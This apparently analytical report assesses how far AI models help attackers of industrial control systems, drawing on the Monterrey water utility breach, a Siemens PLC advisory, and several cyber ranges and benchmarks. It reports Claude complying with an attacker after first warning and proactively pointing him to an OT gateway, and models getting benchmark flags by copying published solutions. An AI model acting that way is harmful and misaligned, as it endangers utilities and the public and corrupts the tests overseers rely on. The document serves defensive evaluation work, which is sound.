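### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of data with the help of commercial AI models. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's working material, which, according to Check Point Research, included 1,088 of the attacker's prompts and 5,317 commands that AI carried out in response. Gambit asked Dragos to examine one of the intrusions, at the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. Dragos analysed more than 350 files, mostly attack scripts written by AI, and summarised the results in *AI in the Breach*.

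Anthropic's Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January, Claude surveyed it and found a server running an industrial gateway, which connects control equipment with business systems. Although the attacker had not asked about OT, Claude identified the gateway as a valuable target and a route towards critical infrastructure. It studied the vendor's documentation, compiled likely passwords and tried them automatically. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that two rounds of attempts failed, after which the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system.

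Claude also wrote the attacker's main toolkit, a 17,000-line program, and revised it whenever something failed. Dragos estimates that the model reduced days or weeks of development to hours. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied. Anthropic later banned the accounts.

A competent hacker could have done nearly all of this without AI. Dragos describes the techniques as publicly documented and the tools as neither novel nor sophisticated. Trying likely passwords takes no knowledge of water treatment, and anyone curious about the gateway could have looked up the product. But this attacker might never have looked into the gateway without Claude, which seems to have supplied the target. Help Net Security reports that the attacker was looking for data to steal, and told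 Claude to attack the gateway only after Claude drew attention to it.

Nobody knows how skilled the attacker was, or whether the same person would have noticed the gateway after a few more days in the network. It is also unclear what a correct password would have given access to, because the platform behind the login page could monitor and control equipment, and Dragos does not say how much of either function the utility had set up. The intrusion ended before the attacker needed to operate a controller or understand the process, so it provides no evidence about whether Claude could have helped with either.

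The record of the Monterrey case shows AI recognising an industrial product on a network, but not predicting what a valve setting will do to a compressor, which is far harder. Help Net Security therefore reads too much into the case when it treats Monterrey as the point at which AI began to supply the knowledge that most attackers would need to damage plants but lack. Although Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks and recommends more of it, the company states that current models do not provide novel OT capabilities and that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

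### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, the NSA, CISA, FBI and two other US agencies issued another advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A), about attackers who were using AI to prepare for attacks on Siemens controllers. The advisory reports that the attackers used AI to write scripts that could read and change a controller's memory, configuration and control logic. They disguised these scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and used AI to revise them quickly. They used internet scanning services to look for poorly protected controllers, and their targets included controllers built for safety functions. The agencies believe that the attackers are studying sites and refining their methods so that they can cause disruption later.

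This brings AI closer to the equipment than it got in Monterrey, where Claude never got past a login page. The scripts communicate with controllers in Siemens' own protocol, a skill that an ordinary IT test would not measure. But the scripts relied on open-source software that already handles the protocol, so the AI did not have to work it out. The attackers also used public information about known weaknesses.

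A programmer with some industrial experience could therefore have written similar tools by hand, if more slowly. AI may have helped most if the attackers were programmers who had never worked with a PLC, but the agencies do not describe their background. Attackers also do not always need custom tools. The Iranian-affiliated group described in AA26-097A had already copied programs from Siemens controllers with the manufacturer's engineering software.

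The advisory leaves more questions unanswered than the Monterrey investigation did. It names no attacker, AI model or victim, and it does not explain how the agencies established that AI had written the scripts. The attackers wrote values to controllers, but the agencies can only suggest why and report no resulting disruption. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* therefore describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing. The agencies say the threat is active, not theoretical, whereas Siemens's bulletin refers to a "potential active threat".

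The agencies also state that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to produce working tools of this kind. That is plausible, given how well current models write code, but the agencies have not published a comparison with attackers who worked without AI or said how often the scripts failed. Their warning is a judgement by people with access to secret evidence, and outsiders cannot use it to estimate uplift.

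The number of possible targets is also uncertain. On 30 July, Censys found 4,117 exposed controllers of one widely used Siemens model, 86 per cent of them in Greece, Spain, Italy and Austria. The advisory concerns installations in the United States, but the same scripts would presumably work on these controllers elsewhere.

### More attackers, faster work or new abilities

The best-supported effect of AI is that it speeds up attackers' work. In Monterrey, Claude wrote and repaired tools within hours and identified the gateway within hours of the attacker's entry into the office network. Dragos bases its comparison with manual work on experience, not a control group, but the recovered files show how quickly the tools changed, with one going from a basic version to a fully usable one in two days. Faster work leaves defenders less time between a breach of the office network and an attempt on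 the plant, though it matters less if the attacker is waiting for the right moment anyway.

AI could also bring more attackers to OT. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more criminals and spies attack IT than OT, and that a model that points out industrial systems will steer some of these attackers towards plants. The Monterrey attacker fits this description, having shown no prior interest in OT. This is a single case, though, and the attempt failed because of a sound password. More attempts may not lead to more successful attacks, and an extortionist who comes across a control system may prefer to leave it alone.

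AI is likely to add fewer attackers where devices are exposed, because attacking them already takes little skill. Someone who can find a controller and change its password does not need an AI model to explain how the plant works. A model might still help that person attack more sites or more brands of equipment. If attacks on weakly protected controllers increase, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase is due to AI rather than to a war or a method that spread between groups.

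Neither case shows an ability that no one had before. Dragos found no novel industrial techniques in Monterrey, and the Siemens scripts build on public software and known weaknesses. But if the Monterrey attacker could not have recognised the gateway on their own, Claude gave that attacker a new ability, one that any OT engineer already had. An evaluation that tests only for techniques unknown to experts would miss this kind of help.

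Claude's most distinctive contribution in Monterrey was noticing an industrial system that nobody had asked about, before the attacker had made such a system a target. A test that tells the model what to attack could easily miss this ability, and capture-the-flag tasks, PLCBench and most cyber ranges set the goal in advance. A test could measure the ability by placing control equipment in a larger office network and recording whether the model reports the equipment as important.

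No public evidence shows a model helping a real attacker with the last stage of an attack, which is choosing a change that would damage a machine or defeat a safety system. The closest example of such work is the altered safety logic described in AA26-097A, but the agencies do not connect it with AI. Models may be unable to give this help, or attackers may not have asked for it yet. Testing models on a real controller and a simulated process could distinguish between these explanations, which incident reports cannot do.

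They also lag behind the technology. The Monterrey attacker worked with models available in January 2026. By May, AISI had seen a newer model complete an industrial range in some attempts, so the failure at the gateway is weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a current model. The sample is also skewed. Gambit could reconstruct the campaign because it obtained material from the attacker's servers, and Anthropic could ban the accounts because the attacker used its service. Someone who ran an openly available model on private hardware and secured the files would leave investigators with at most some scripts, and perhaps no way to tell who or what had written them.

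## What general cyber tests measure

Most public claims about current models rest on tests, because incident reports describe what attackers did with older models. Nearly all of these tests use IT targets. They range from puzzles an expert could finish in minutes to simulated company networks that can take a model more than a day to break into, and their criteria for success differ.

### Short tasks and time horizons

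The UK's AISI sorts its capture-the-flag tasks into four levels of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the highest level, expert. A year later, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73 per cent of the time.

A success rate depends on which tasks the testers chose, so AISI also converts results on short tasks into a time horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the method. AISI first assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole suite and calculates the time horizon from the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. That is the time an expert would need, not the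 time the model took, and it applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite.

AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, or grew roughly threefold each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or roughly sixfold growth each year. Leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data on software engineering from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar rate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

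One reason is that the suite has too few hard tasks. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, to keep results comparable over time. This limit is low, and without it GPT-5.5 solved the sixth task every time too. Success rates then become too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

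The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and breaking into web applications. A horizon of several hours on these tasks does not mean a model could do several hours of other kinds of work, such as figuring out from a plant's documents which valve matters.

### How models obtain flags

Capture-the-flag tests credit a model with carrying out the attack if it submits the right flag. Milner, Shao and colleagues checked this assumption in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), using the logs of 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 challenges from four widely used benchmarks. They looked for where each flag first appeared and whether a genuine attack on the target came before it. Two AI models judged the logs separately. Security researchers then reviewed a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the verdicts, and agreed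 with 93.5 per cent of the solves judged genuine and 86.7 per cent of those judged to lack a demonstrated attack.

The models recovered 1,056 flags. The model had carried out an attack in 72.9 per cent of cases and had worked out the flag by reasoning, which human reviewers confirmed, in another 10.9 per cent. The other 16.2 per cent involved neither an attack nor confirmed reasoning. Most of the flags in this last group were visible somewhere in the challenge, and the model had remembered or looked up the answer in only 17 cases. In one of those 17, the model could not connect to the target, so it found the organisers' published solution and copied the flag from there.

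When Milner and colleagues counted only executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4 and 22.6 percentage points and the ranking changed. This correction probably overstates how inflated the scores are, because reasoning out the answer can be a legitimate way to solve a puzzle. Unsupported flags made up 8.6 per cent of the total on one benchmark and 31 per cent on another. The study did not include AISI's tasks, so it does not show how many of the institute's results have the same fault.

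The logs also show that little of a typical puzzle takes place after the break-in. The models spent 52 per cent of their steps on reconnaissance and less than 2 per cent on anything after exploiting the target, mostly reading the flag. An attacker who wanted to damage a pump would still have much of the work to do after breaking in.

### The Last Ones

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of AISI's corporate range, The Last Ones. It completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times its limit for short tasks, and expects that a larger budget would have raised the scores.

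The simulated company is an easy target. AISI built an attack route into its network, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had initial access. Some plant owners probably have such networks, since SANS often found weak separation and poor monitoring behind industrial breaches. The result does not show whether the model could take over a well-protected network, which AISI built its next ranges to test.

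### Zero Energy

The hardest of these ranges is Zero Energy, which AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the US security company SpecterOps helped build it and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The corporate, management and research parts of the company each have their own system of Windows accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run security software.

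According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through such a network when nobody has deliberately left one. The models started on a machine that could reach the network, but they had no account on the network. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and AISI gave them no further guidance.

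AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that two of the three OpenAI models tested solved the range in every completed run.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

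*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides applying known tools, the two successful models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

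AISI attached several caveats. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so members of the public might not be able to get the same performance from them. The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI system responded to intrusions. AISI also turned off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked updates issued from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users, cloud services or old equipment.

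The models also had a better foothold than AISI intended. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first compromising the company's outward-facing machines. Zero Energy is therefore stronger evidence that a model can take over a hardened company's internal systems after reaching them than that it can break in from outside. The lack of responders is probably the more serious limitation. A median run lasted 15 hours or more and involved repeated experiments, which would have given an alert security team many chances to notice and intervene.

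In other respects, the test may understate what the models can do. AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. It did not measure uplift.

### Counting what an attack costs

Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but the newer one needed well under half the time and money. Such savings are central to the method in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google DeepMind. The paper argues that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise needed for stages that used to require a lot. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. A model that did much of that work would let more people attempt attacks that only well-resourced groups could carry out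 before. Speeding up a stage that was already easy and inexpensive would make much less difference.

The method borrows from the way economists measure inflation. Rodriguez and colleagues assembled a "basket" of seven typical attack patterns, such as phishing and malware, based partly on more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They used incident records and expert interviews to identify the stages of each pattern that require the most time, skill and other resources from attackers. Testers would then measure how far a model reduces those requirements by checking how quickly and reliably it completes a stage, how much skill its user still needs, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. A combined score would give more weight to the most common or critical attack patterns and stages.

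The first trial used 50 unpublished challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early model by current standards, solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI mainly increased attackers' speed and scale and did not give them new abilities. However, the trial was more conventional than the method, because it used capture-the-flag tasks and scored them by the share of successful attempts. The model could issue at most 30 commands per challenge. Success under those conditions is at best indirect evidence that an attack now takes fewer resources.

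The same reasoning would suit industrial attacks. Stuxnet and Triton took a lot of work, including learning how the equipment behaved and rehearsing on a copy, so testers would measure whether a model reduces that work. But Rodriguez and colleagues chose their attack patterns partly by how often they occur, which favours attacks on IT, since planned sabotage of machinery is rare. Stuxnet does appear in the framework, but as an example of an attack that exploits an unknown software flaw. The sample tasks for the last stage, in which an attacker achieves the goal, involve only stealing or encrypting data. A set of patterns that gave more weight to severity could include an attack that damages a pump or turbine.

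### How far the tests cover an industrial attack

The general tests cover the three stages of an industrial attack very unevenly.

| Test | What counts as success | Reaching the control network | Operating a controller | Causing a lasting physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks | Completing a self-contained hacking task | Separate skills | Reverse engineering, a related skill | Not tested |
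| The Last Ones | Steps towards control of a company network | Moving through a weakly defended network | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zero Energy | Administrative control of the research systems | Entering a protected part of a network | Analysing protocols, but not industrial ones | Not tested |
| Google DeepMind's challenges | A correct flag | Separate skills, avoiding detection, and attacks on small networks | Not tested | Not tested |

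General cyber tests cover the first stage well. Many control networks run on Windows computers, and separating a plant's network from the office is much like separating a company's research network from the rest of its systems. Zero Energy shows that the best models can sometimes cross such a boundary on their own, and many plants have weaker defences. The first stage may be enough for an attack like the one on Colonial Pipeline.

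This coverage still has gaps. None of the AISI ranges requires a model to stay hidden for months, as the Triton attackers did, or to recognise a route specific to industry, such as the private mobile network that linked a Polish wind farm to a power plant. The tests also provide little evidence about attacks on exposed devices, which bypass the office network.

The second stage depends partly on skills that general tests measure. The Triton attackers had to work out a proprietary protocol, and reverse engineering is part of AISI's short suite. The Zero Energy runs also involved analysing protocols. A model that can learn how an unfamiliar Windows service behaves might learn an unfamiliar PLC in much the same way. That is a reasonable guess, but a high score on either test does not confirm it, because neither contains a PLC. To check it, testers would have to give the same models both kinds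 of task, which AISI's industrial range and the benchmarks built for OT make possible.

The Astra models solved Zero Energy by learning from experiments, an approach that may also work less well in a plant. A failed experiment on a range wastes only time and tokens, but one on a live process can stop the process and expose the intruder, as the Triton attackers found. This is no obstacle to an attacker who wants a shutdown and doesn't care how it happens, but it matters more to one who has to stay hidden until a planned moment.

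The general tests provide almost no evidence about the third stage. Success depends on obtaining data or controlling a computer, so a model can get full marks without predicting anything about a physical machine. A low score does not rule out process knowledge either, because a model could be poor at breaking into networks and still explain to a plant engineer how a refrigeration system fails.

### When models solve every task

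A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure improvement. AISI's short suite is saturated even with its tight token limit. The success rate on the Zero Energy range was saturated the first time AISI used it. The range took five months to build, and AISI estimated in February that the length of tasks models can handle doubles in slightly less time than that.

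Zero Energy also gave poor early warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed one, with no intermediate result from which AISI could have seen that a solution was close. Counting steps, as AISI does on The Last Ones, makes such a jump less surprising. Time and cost remain informative once a model succeeds every time, as the difference between the two Astra models shows.

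Harder tests of general cyber ability still exist. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that require a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the top category, "elite". GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent in each of the first three categories. FrontierCyber can therefore still measure progress in finding flaws, but an industrial attacker needs other abilities too.

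High scores on such tests do not mean that attacks have become more common. In early November 2026, a month before the Zero Energy results, British officials pointed to a surge in software flaws found by vendors. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Attackers may need time to adopt new models, or safeguards may be stopping some of them. The officials still expected a sharp increase. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published alongside the Zero Energy results, warns that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

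While models were still failing on simple corporate ranges, plants that attackers could reach only through the office network had some reassurance, since a model that could not cross that network could not attack the plant by itself. The Zero Energy results largely remove that reassurance, but they do not show that the same models could damage the plant. Two models with perfect scores could differ greatly in how well they understand a turbine, and a later model that was much better at predicting physical effects would get the same score on an IT test that earlier models had already solved.

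Risk ratings can also fail to show whether a model can attack industrial systems. OpenAI gives its highest cyber rating, "Critical", to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6.2 Astra received this rating at its launch in November, and Constantin reports that AISI considers the Zero Energy results consistent with it. If a later model could also sabotage machinery, OpenAI would have no higher cyber rating to give it. That would matter little if the safeguards for a Critical model already prevented it from helping with industrial attacks, but a test on a corporate network with the safeguards switched off cannot show whether they do.

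## Simulated attacks on industrial sites

To learn whether a model that can take over a company's computers can also attack its machinery, testers need a site with both. At least three organisations have published results from such sites. The UK's AISI has a cyber range with an industrial part, a US government laboratory has a simulated water treatment plant, and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton has a laboratory with factory equipment.

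### Cooling Tower

AISI's industrial range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It has seven steps, compared with 32 in the institute's corporate range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A model has to work through the IT steps before it can reach the control system. The other conditions, including the token limit and the lack of defenders, are the same as in the corporate range.

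Like the first version of Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 failed to complete the range, and The Decoder reports that it also got stuck on the IT steps. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and was, according to AISI, the first model to do so.

The two failures are not evidence of how much either model knew about OT, because a model that never gets past the IT systems never sends a command to a controller. It would get the same score whether it knew a great deal about industrial equipment or nothing. The failures did show that neither model could attack this site by itself from the foothold AISI gave it, but someone who already had access to the equipment might have got useful help from either.

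A completion is more informative, because the model has to finish the industrial steps too. The newer Mythos Preview therefore had enough OT skill for this range. It is hard to judge how much skill that took, because AISI's posts on the model do not describe the industrial steps or mention whether the range simulates a physical process.

The improvement between April and May may not reflect better OT skill either. The newer version also completed the corporate range, which contains no industrial equipment, twice as often as the first, so better hacking of ordinary computers could explain both gains. The first version might already have managed the industrial steps if testers had let it start there.

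Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. The result is now seven months old, and AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving suggest that current models would do considerably better.

### What a score for each stage would add

The completion rate on a range like this is the share of attempts in which the model reaches the control network, multiplied by the share of those attempts in which it goes on to finish the attack. Very different combinations of the two can produce the same completion rate. For example, a model that completes three attempts in ten might have reached the control network in all ten or only in those three.

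Both models would score 30 per cent, so a safety team that saw only the overall score could not tell them apart. The first is good at breaking into networks but usually fails at the equipment, while the second seldom reaches the equipment but succeeds whenever it does. The second would be more helpful to someone attacking an exposed device, because the attacker would not have to get through an office network first. Its score would also rise quickly with any improvement in ordinary hacking, whereas the first model would have to get better at handling industrial equipment.

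AISI already publishes the average number of steps completed on its corporate range. For Cooling Tower, its posts on Mythos Preview report only whether the model completed it. Reporting how many attempts reached the control network would distinguish the two cases above.

Even that count could mislead, because a model that has used most of its tokens on the IT steps may run out before it can finish the industrial ones. The attempts that reach the equipment may also be unusual ones in which the model happened to find a quick route. Testers could avoid both problems by starting some attempts inside the control network with a full token budget. They would not need to build a new range, and the results would also provide some evidence about attackers who already have that access. But Cooling Tower has only seven steps in total, so its industrial part must be short, and a single difficult step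 could decide the score.

### A simulated water treatment plant

In summer 2025, researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a simulated water treatment plant. The test was meant to help defenders, and Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* presents it as a proof of concept for defence. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) describes ALOHA, the AI agent that the laboratory built around Claude.

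After a cyberattack, defenders often receive only a written account of what happened. To check whether their new protections would stop the same attack, they have to rebuild the attack, a process called adversary emulation. A complex attack may have 100 steps. According to PNNL, rebuilding one can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, and programmers have to fix new errors by hand each time they run the rebuilt attack.

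With ALOHA, a person describes the attack in plain English. Claude turns the description into a series of actions, partly with tools the researchers wrote in advance, and corrects errors as they come up. The agent then runs the attack in an isolated environment, the defenders strengthen their protections, and the cycle repeats. For the water plant, the researchers used one of the industrial test platforms that PNNL operates for CISA. It represents both the computers and the physical process.

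PNNL estimates that the work on an attack of more than 100 steps took three hours instead of weeks. Anthropic writes that the agent reconstructed the attack in three hours, whereas PNNL writes that defending against it took three hours. Neither account mentions a team that rebuilt the same attack by hand, so the estimated saving is based on the laboratory's experience of how long such work normally takes.

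The experiment is evidence that a model can speed up an attack that somebody else has already worked out. ALOHA starts from a description that can contain the hardest part of an industrial attack, which is deciding what equipment to interfere with and how. Claude did not have to discover this by studying the plant. Anthropic's one example of ingenuity also comes from the IT side. When a ready-made tool for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, Claude noticed and switched to another known method. Neither account reports what happened to the simulated water treatment process.

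An attacker could presumably use a similar system to copy an attack from a published incident report. Plants differ, so a copy would often fail, but Kristopher Willis, one of the PNNL researchers, says that ALOHA adapts attacks to particular hardware and software. Most attackers, however, lack the realistic plant model that the researchers had, on which the agent could make mistakes and try again.

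### Booz Allen's factory laboratory

Booz Allen's test, which became public in October 2026, produced the highest score. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios in the company's isolated OT laboratory. The models reached the control network from a compromised point on the edge of the network in just over 16 minutes. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026) adds that the laboratory represented a factory and that the models operated a robot arm.

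Accounts of the test disagree about what the 16 minutes cover. Townsend describes them as the time taken to reach the control network. 三村 also includes the models' actions inside that network, and Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, includes the manipulation of physical equipment. Townsend's version covers only the IT part of the attack, while the other two also give some indication of how fast the models learned to operate a controller.

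A technical report on the test is hard to find, and the press summaries omit much of what a reader would need to judge it, including the models' names, how many attempts each one had, what tools and information the testers supplied, and whether anyone was watching for intruders. 三村 mentions human approval, but it is unclear whether this means that a person approved the models' actions during the test or that factories should adopt such approval as a protection.

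How the result should be interpreted may depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds 30 per cent of the time, as Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, and gets ten attempts at each scenario. It would then have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in any one scenario, and about an 80 per cent chance of doing so in all eight. If Booz Allen counted an objective as met after a single success, a model that failed most of its attempts could still be recorded as meeting every objective.

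A model's tools also affect how well it performs, as the company's earlier work shows. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks models by how far they get in an attack on a business network, with control of that network as the final goal. Claude Mythos scored 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 with a score of 13. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that adding inexpensive software closed the gap. Booz Allen concludes that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers will use models together with tools. If the company gave the models such software in the factory test, they might have done much worse without it.

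Booz Allen also sells protection against such attacks. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises help with writing OT security policies and security assessments, of which the company has carried out more than 500. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* offers monitoring for industrial systems. The company announced a new AI security product together with its earlier ranking, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided*. *The Offensive Frontier* calls for binding deadlines for critical infrastructure to be ready for AI attackers. Such deadlines would probably bring the company more work.

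The company has assessed hundreds of industrial sites, so it should know how to build a realistic one, and its commercial interest does not make the result wrong. But that interest gives it a reason to publicise dramatic findings, and outsiders cannot check this one without the missing details.

The robot arm test still goes further than the other two, since neither AISI nor PNNL reports moving any equipment. But its effect is easy to predict, because a robot arm is designed to move on command, much as a breaker is designed to open. Harming a chemical process or a water supply can be harder, because the damage may depend on how the process behaves over the next hour. The press summaries mention no broken equipment and no attempt to defeat a safety system.

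It is also unclear how much the models had to learn about industrial protocols. 三村 lists the authenticated connections of supervisory systems among the dangers. A controller accepts commands sent over such a connection, so an intruder who takes over the supervisory computer may not need to know the controller's protocol. The attackers who blacked out parts of Ukraine in 2015 used a similar approach, opening breakers from the operators' screens.

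### Comparing the three tests

The tests differ in nearly every respect that affects the score, and the published accounts leave several gaps.

| | Cooling Tower | PNNL water plant | Booz Allen factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Simulated network with an industrial part | Detailed model of the computers and the process | Isolated laboratory with physical equipment |
| Starting access | Inside the network | Not reported | A compromised point on the network's edge |
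| Human help | None after the instructions | A description of the attack and ready-made tools | Unclear |
| Defenders | None | Improved protections between attacks | Not reported |
| Physical effect | Not reported | Not reported | Equipment moved, no damage reported |
| Result | 3 of 10 attempts completed | More than 100 steps in three hours | Every objective met in eight scenarios |

Models improved a great deal between May and October, but that may not fully explain the step from 3 in 10 to a perfect record. Booz Allen's site may also have been easier, its tools better or its way of counting more generous, and nobody has published results for the same model on both sites. AISI's latest results, from December, are for its Zero Energy range, which has no industrial equipment. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports newer industrial tests by the security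 company Frenos, but they covered only attack planning.

The 16 minutes are also hard to compare with the speed of real attacks. Even during the 11 days at the smaller Polish power plant, the intruders had to search a larger network without getting caught, and a laboratory run leaves most of this out. The figure is more useful as a warning about response times, because if a model can cross a small factory network in a quarter of an hour, a security team that reviews its alerts the next morning will be too late to stop it.

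The lack of defenders probably distorts these tests less than it does a test on a well-run company network, because many plants have poor monitoring. But industrial sites have operators, and none of the accounts mentions any in the simulations. Operators' quick response limited the harm in Ukraine in 2015 and at the smaller Polish plant, whereas a simulation without operators has no one to restart a stopped pump. Testers could add a person, or a program that follows the plant's emergency procedures, and measure how long the disruption lasts.

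Sites like these are hard for an AI developer to build alone. Anthropic acknowledges that PNNL had expertise and equipment that an AI company would not have, and that neither organisation could have run the water plant experiment without the other. A developer that wanted to score every model on industrial attacks before release would need regular access to a laboratory like PNNL. A software-only range would be easier to reuse, but its simulated equipment might not behave like real equipment.

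## Tests on industrial protocols and real controllers

Two university groups have tested models that start with access to industrial equipment and don't have to get through a company network first. CritBench, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, uses software that emulates substation devices. PLCBench, from Zhejiang University and the University of Bristol, uses real PLCs. A failure on either test is therefore evidence about a model's OT skill, unlike a failure on Cooling Tower.

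### Substation tasks

In a digital substation, protective relays and other devices exchange measurements and commands over a data network, in formats set by an international standard. In April 2026, Keppler and colleagues published 81 tasks about these substations. Thirty ask the model to read configuration files, for example to count the devices or find an undocumented change between two versions. Another 30 use recorded network traffic, and the harder ones require the model to recognise the same device in two recordings.

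In the remaining 21 tasks, the model connects to an emulated device over the network. Some live tasks only involve gathering information. In others, the model must change something, such as the position of a circuit breaker or the current at which a relay reacts. The testers' software then checks the device's internal state, so a model cannot pass by wrongly reporting success.

The group tested three OpenAI models and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5, which anyone can download and run. Each model attempted the tasks with and without tools written for the benchmark. The tools let a model call a ready-made function to read or write a value in the right protocol. Without them, it relies almost entirely on general terminal commands. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved without the tools, then with them.

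| Model | Configuration files (30 tasks) | Recorded traffic (30 tasks) | Live devices (21 tasks) | All 81 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7 → 94.7 | 85.0 → 93.3 | 60.1 → 98.1 | 82.5 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5 → 96.9 | 90.0 → 86.7 | 25.5 → 82.4 | 69.8 → 89.4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4 → 97.4 | 75.0 → 86.7 | 31.2 → 82.6 | 67.9 → 89.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 → 96.1 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 48.3 → 76.6 | 69.9 → 86.3 |
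| GPT-5 nano | 46.7 → 79.1 | 23.3 → 33.3 | 39.9 → 57.2 | 36.3 → 56.5 |

GPT-5.1's rise from 60.1 to 98.1 per cent covers only the live tasks. Over all 81 tasks, it gained 12.6 percentage points. Keppler and colleagues also report that the average success rate rose from 58.1 to 77.8 per cent "across equal conditions", but the five overall scores in their table average about 65 per cent without the tools and 83 per cent with them. They do not explain the difference, which may come from how they selected or weighted the runs. The average gain is 18 to 20 points on either calculation. On the live tasks alone, the average score nearly doubled, from 41 to 79 per cent.

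### Missing skill or missing tools

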